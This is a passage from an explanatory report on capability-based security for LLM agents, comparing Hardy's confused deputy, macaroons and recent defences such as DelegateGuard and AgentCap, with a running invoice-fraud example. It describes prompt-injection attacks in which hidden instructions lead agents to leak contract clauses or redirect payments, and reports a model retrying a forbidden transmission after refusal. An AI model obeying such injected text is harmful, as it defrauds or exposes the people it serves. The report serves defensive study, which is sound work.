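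The two sides disagree less than their descriptions of the mesh suggest, since all three groups want to add checks on meaning and recognise that such checks are less dependable than fixed rules. Steinder and Franke note that current tools often use a language model to judge the text, which makes enforcement unpredictable. An agent mesh could be a useful extra check on the invoice service's emails, but the company should still compare every new account number with its confirmed list.

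## How far the comparison with capability-based security holds

Mesh rules and gateway grants both start with the caller's name and look up what that caller may do. In capability-based security, an older approach, a program presents a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Several recent systems for controlling language models use the term, and some also apply the idea. The comparison helps explain why per-service authorisation doesn't stop the fraudster's email.

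### The original idea

In *Thinking About Capabilities*, Shapiro (2004) credits the term "capability" to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. They were writing about computers that ran many people's programs at once, where one program could damage another's data. In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory, and gives the actions the computation may perform on it, such as reading or writing. The computation refers to an object by its position in the list, so it has no way to ask for an object that isn't listed.

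A program can also start another program and give it some of its capabilities, perhaps in a weaker form. For example, if the first program can read and write a block, it can give the new program permission only to read it. A program cannot pass on a right that it lacks, so rights can narrow but never widen as they pass from one holder to the next. This rule is called attenuation.

### Hardy's compiler

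*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) makes the best-known argument for capabilities with a story about the computing company Tymshare. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

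No simple check would have fixed this. If the compiler refused to write debugging output to that directory, it would also block people who had a good reason to write there. If it protected only the billing file, the directory's other sensitive files would remain exposed. Tymshare's programmers then let the compiler "switch hats" by specifying whether it was using its own permission or the customer's. But some programs needed more than two hats, and the method didn't extend easily to permissions for things other than files.

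Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability to supply, so typing the file's name would have no effect.

When a stranger's email supplies the account number, the invoice service is in much the same position as the compiler was when the customer supplied the file name.

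### Why a list of permitted callers falls short

An access control list records who may use a resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that such lists and capabilities stop being equivalent once programs start to make requests and pass on rights. Many people regard the two as the same information arranged in different ways. In a table with programs down the side and resources across the top, each column is an access control list and each row is a program's list of capabilities.

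With an access control list, a program gets the name of a resource and the right to use it separately. The name can come from anyone, including an attacker, while the right comes from the program's own identity. The program combines them when it makes the request, so an attacker who supplies the name can cause the program to misuse its own right, which is known as the confused deputy problem. With a capability, whoever names the resource must also supply the right to use it.

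Access control lists also create what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone it recognises. Because the program doesn't select which authority to use, it cannot reserve one for a particular purpose.

Suppose the company's payment program accepted only references to accounts, not account numbers, and staff created a reference each time they confirmed an account by telephone. The fraudster's email could contain any account number, but the service would hold no reference for that account and so could not pass it to the payment program. The list of confirmed accounts recommended earlier gives much the same protection, but every program that pays suppliers must be written to check the list, whereas a program that accepts only references can't skip the check.

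Capabilities let a program avoid the confused deputy problem but don't guarantee that it will. As Miller and colleagues point out, a program that tries each of its capabilities until one works can still use the wrong one, so it has to keep track of what each is for.

Critics have also objected that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues reply that an intermediary can solve this. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, she gives him a reference to a small forwarding program and later tells that program to stop forwarding. Jerry Leichter, whom Frantz (2015) quotes on a cryptography mailing list, complained that the paper answers objections by extending the model. That seems a little unfair here, because the forwarding program needs only ordinary capabilities, and another researcher had described it in 1974. But someone does have to set it up in advance.

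### Tokens that a holder can narrow

An operating system can keep the list of capabilities for all its programs. Services on the internet have no shared operating system, so they need a token they can send to each other. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes one such design. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, called caveats, which any holder can add to but not remove from.

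The design relies on a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. For a storage service with a secret key `K`, the codes might be:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "chunk in 100..500")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation == read")
```

The service first issues a token that contains the identifier and `s0` and gives access to every chunk of stored data. To share only part of that access, the holder writes the caveat about chunks, uses `s0` as the key to compute `s1`, and passes on everything except `s0`. The next holder can add the read-only caveat in the same way but can't remove the caveat about chunks, because that would require `s0`. When a request arrives, the storage service recomputes the codes from `K` and checks that the last one matches and that the request satisfies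 every caveat.

A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that the user belongs to a certain group or that nobody has revoked the token.

If a gateway accepted macaroons, the invoice service could add "no tools" and "expires in five minutes" to a copy of its own token and give that copy to the program that reads emails, without asking the gateway for a new credential.

Birgisson and colleagues claim only that macaroons are more efficient and easier to adopt than older systems based on public-key certificates, and they list as a drawback that only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. A macaroon is a bearer credential, so a thief can use a copy unless a caveat prevents it. By the standard of Miller and colleagues, it is closer to a key than to a true capability, because the holder can send a copy to anyone. In the systems they have in mind, a program can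 pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach.

### Three meanings of "capability"

Papers on the security of language models use the word for at least three different things, which would treat the fraudster's payment change differently:

| Meaning | Where it appears | What happens to the fraudster's call |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that the model may see | Mellafe Zuvic's "capability gating" | It passes, because the tool is on the model's list |
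| A record of where a value came from | CaMeL | A policy can refuse it, because the account number came from an email |
| An unforgeable right to use one resource | Hardy; Miller and colleagues | The service has no right to that account, so it cannot make the call |

The title of Mellafe Zuvic's paper, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, is true only of the tool list, because a capability in Hardy's sense is an authorisation by definition. A buyer who reads that a product offers "capability-based security" should therefore ask which of the two the term refers to.

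### Is a gateway key a capability?

A gateway's virtual key might look like a capability because it is a secret that grants access. The table compares a virtual key with the older definition of a capability. The question about narrowing comes from the work on macaroons, and the others come from Miller and colleagues.

| Question | The invoice service's virtual key |
|---|---|
| Does naming a resource carry the right to use it? | No. Any service can write `large-1` in a request, and the gateway looks up the right separately |
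| Does the caller choose which right to use? | No. The key brings the service's whole grant to every request |
| Can the holder make a narrower version by itself? | No. Someone has to create another key at the gateway |
| Can the holder pass it only along a connection that the system controls? | No. It is a string that anyone can copy |

An ordinary gateway key identifies a caller, and the grant behind it works like an access control list. This is true even if the grant has one entry per service, like a row of the access matrix rather than a column. Birgisson and colleagues count API keys among "pure bearer tokens", secrets that give whoever holds them unconditional authority. A gateway adds conditions, but they are the same whether the software is handling a clerk's question or a stranger's email.

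This does limited harm for model requests. A confused invoice service can waste some of its $300 on `small-1`, but it can't reach another model. A company can get closer to capabilities by giving each purpose its own key or identity, as with the planner and reader described earlier. PayPal's workflow tokens, with their signed budgets, come closer still. But none of these credentials specifies a supplier or a bank account, so protecting the payment records requires a capability that applies to the tool call.

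### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies capabilities to agents that hand work to other agents. In its main example, a user asks an orchestrator agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a second agent. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the contract to send its restrictive clauses to an outside address, `external.webhook`.

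Before any agent starts, a program called the task adapter turns the user's request into a grant with seven parts:

```
G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩
```

The table shows the orchestrator's grant and the narrower one it creates for the formatter. The two depths are made up, and the other values come from the paper.

| Part | Meaning | Orchestrator | Formatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `h` | Holder | The orchestrator | The formatter |
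| `p` | Purpose | `contract.summarize` | `contract.summarize/format` |
| `L` | Kinds of data it may carry | `contract.confidential` | `contract.confidential` |
| `O` | Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| `S` | Destinations, called sinks | `user.response`, `internal` | `user.response` |
| `d` | Further delegations allowed | 1 | 0 |
| `r` | Revoked | No | No |

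A capability here is an identifier for one of these grants, and only a separate program, the monitor, can create one. Agents propose actions, and the monitor applies this condition to each:

```
allow action a under capability c if:
    a.actor = c.holder
    a.purpose is within c.purpose
    a.operation ∈ c.operations
    a.labels ⊆ c.labels
    a.sink ∈ c.sinks
    c and every capability it descends from are active
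```

If the formatter follows the hidden instruction and proposes to send the clauses to `external.webhook`, the monitor blocks the proposal because it fails the condition on sinks. The formatter can still send the finished summary to the user, because that action meets all six conditions.

The orchestrator also reads the contract, so the instruction might persuade it to create a helper that can reach the outside address. The attenuation rule prevents this:

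```
allow parent P to create child C if P is active, P.depth > 0, and:
    C.purpose is within P.purpose
    C.labels ⊆ P.labels
    C.operations ⊆ P.operations
    C.sinks ⊆ P.sinks
    C.depth < P.depth
```

The orchestrator's sinks don't include `external.webhook`, so it can't give that sink to a helper. The formatter can't create helpers because its depth is zero.

Revocation cascades, so withdrawing a capability also disables every capability derived from it. If the user cancels the summary while the formatter is waiting in a queue, the formatter may later resume and attempt its action, which would fail the last of the six conditions.

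This works because the monitor looks up the current state of every capability. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) describe the trade-off in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*. A token that a service can check entirely by itself is very hard or even impossible to revoke, but having to ask another system whether the token is still valid slows each transaction. They think the delay is usually worth it, which seems right for payments.

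### What the tests of DelegateGuard show

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to hide an instruction, and three goals: sending data outside, gaining wider authority, and acting after a cancellation. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of those actions.

The attacks were almost certain to be blocked, because each one broke one of the rules above. The researchers acknowledge that such cases mainly test whether the program follows its specification. The models are also small and old, so the figures of 42 and 44 are weak evidence of how often these attacks would fool a current model.

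In a longer test, Qwen2.5-7B could exchange messages between agents and try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in nine of 45 with DelegateGuard. The agents also completed all 45 ordinary runs with DelegateGuard. In one case, the model proposed the same forbidden transmission again after a refusal.

All nine leaks happened in code review, one of the five workflows, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Every attacked run in that workflow leaked, while DelegateGuard prevented all leaks in the other four. The leak rate of 0.20 depends on how many workflows had a public destination, so a company's own rate could be much higher or lower.

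In a separate test of whole workflows, a plain list of permitted destinations also reduced leaks to 0.20. Capabilities did better in ten other cases, all of which DelegateGuard refused and the plain list allowed. In five, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. A company with a single agent and no delegation might get most of the benefit from the list alone.

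The checks on kinds of data also depend on accurate labels. In one set of attacks, the untrusted agent declared its own labels and could leave out the one for secret data. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend that the program that fetches the data attach the labels instead.

### A leak that permissions cannot stop

The code review leaks are an example of a general limit, which Tran-Truong and colleagues state as Proposition 1. It applies to any monitor whose decision depends on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of capabilities, but not on the content or quantity of what an agent sends. If such a monitor permits an agent to use a sink that outsiders can observe, then in at least one possible run the agent sends secret data through that sink and the monitor allows it.

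The proof takes only a few steps. Let `m` be a harmless message and `m′` one that contains the secret. The monitor ignores content and quantity, so:

```
decide(h, p, o, L, s, m) = decide(h, p, o, L, s, m′)
```

The monitor allows `m`, because posting harmless comments is the agent's job. It must then allow `m′` too, and anyone watching the sink can read the secret.

The proof shows that more detailed permissions, with further conditions on purpose or delegation, would not have prevented the nine leaks. It assumes that the agent has the secret, so a company can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping confidential data away from any agent that writes to the public. But a code reviewer can hardly report an undisclosed flaw without knowing about it.

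This is also why a list of permitted recipients could not keep one supplier's prices out of the invoice service's emails to another.

The remaining option is to check content. In the test of whole workflows, a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked legitimate messages, and the agents finished only 20% of their ordinary tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues suggest using capabilities everywhere and checking content only at destinations that outsiders can see, but they have not yet built this combination.

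### AgentCap: a capability for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a new capability for each tool call instead of one for a whole task. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine runs seven checks, including whether the stated purpose is on a permitted list, whether the agent has authority for any required earlier step, and whether a trusted source supports any protected arguments. If the call passes, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action and resource. A separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In the paper's sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

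An agent can pass its token to another agent in the same session under these rules, where the primes mark the new token:

```
action′ = action        resource′ = resource
budget′ ≤ budget        expiry′ ≤ expiry        depth′ < depth
```

The budget is a number of calls. These rules can shorten how long a right lasts but can't narrow what it covers. If a token covers all of a company's transfers, so does every token derived from it. DelegateGuard, by contrast, can remove individual destinations and kinds of data when an agent delegates.

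On the AgentDojo tasks, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5.4 completed when no attack was present by 7.2 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o aimed only to make the model write something misleading. Others used arguments that the policy did not protect, or values from fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

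These results come from one run in each setting, with fixed attacks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work. They wrote the policies by hand from the benchmark's own tools and tasks, but froze them before testing.

It's also unclear how much the capabilities contributed. The fraudster's account number would fail AgentCap's check on where the recipient came from, and that check resembles CaMeL's records more than Hardy's capabilities. An agent can get a token for any call the policy allows just by proposing it, so the token gives no further protection if the engine approves a bad call. The tokens do stop agents from widening or reusing each other's rights, and AgentCap rejected all nine such attempts in controlled tests.

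AgentCap's trust score could even help an attacker. Each agent starts with a score of 0.8. A refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome raises it by 1% of the remaining distance to 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single refused call would reduce a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could send money again. A fraudster who couldn't steal a payment could therefore still stop payments by sending one malicious email. A company that used such a score would probably want a person to review the refusal and restore the agent's rights.

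### A model cannot hold a capability

Hardy's solution relies on the compiler to use each capability for its proper purpose. This is reasonable for a compiler, because the line of code that writes statistics always uses the statistics file. A language model has no such lines, and the supplier's email can affect everything it writes afterwards.

A model can't keep a token secret or ensure that a reference came from a trusted source. If the text `account-17` stands for a confirmed bank account, an attacker can put `account-17` in an email and the model can copy it into a call.

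The surrounding program, or runtime, has to hold the capabilities and treat whatever the model writes as a request. DelegateGuard keeps its capabilities in the monitor. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a wallet, a separate program that holds an agent's keys and gives out only signed results, so that no key enters the model's input. Their paper reports no measurements, but CapSeal showed with web keys that a similar arrangement works. Keeping capabilities outside the model also fits the 1966 design, in which the operating system held the list of capabilities and a program could only give a position in it.

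The comparison fails when a model has several capabilities to choose from. If the runtime holds references to 200 confirmed accounts, an email can cause the model to pick the wrong supplier's account. ScopeGate's separate lists left the same gap. The runtime can reduce this risk by making only a few references available for each task, such as those to supplier S-1042's accounts.

### Turning a request into a grant

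Someone also has to decide which permissions each task needs. DelegateGuard leaves this to the task adapter, which fills in prepared templates, and the rest of the system depends on the adapter being right. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by changing the adapter's output while leaving the monitor unchanged. When they added one outside address to the grant, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they left out the permission to transmit, all 45 ordinary tasks failed. A company would notice the missing permission within minutes because work would stop, but it might not notice the extra address until someone exploited it.

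A model could write the grants, but Mellafe Zuvic calls that circular, since an injection could corrupt them too. The danger is smaller if the model reads only the user's request, as in ToolFence, though the grants can still fail to match what the task needs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap, for which they wrote the policies by hand, with Progent, for which GPT-4o wrote the policies during each task. Both let through about the same share of attacks, but the agents completed 74.9% of tasks under attack with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent. Progent's generated policies often allowed only the values GPT-4o had predicted, and so blocked legitimate calls.

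Some requests are too vague for even a perfect reader to turn into a grant. A clerk who types "deal with the supplier's latest email" might want a summary, a reply or a new bank account on file, and probably hasn't decided which. Hardy's customer would not have had this problem, because supplying a capability for a file both chooses the file and permits its use.

The invoice company could copy this for changes to payment records, the action that matters most. A clerk would open the supplier's page and pick an account that staff have confirmed, and that choice would give the service a capability to make that one change. The clerk could still ask for summaries in ordinary language, since they need no authority over payments.
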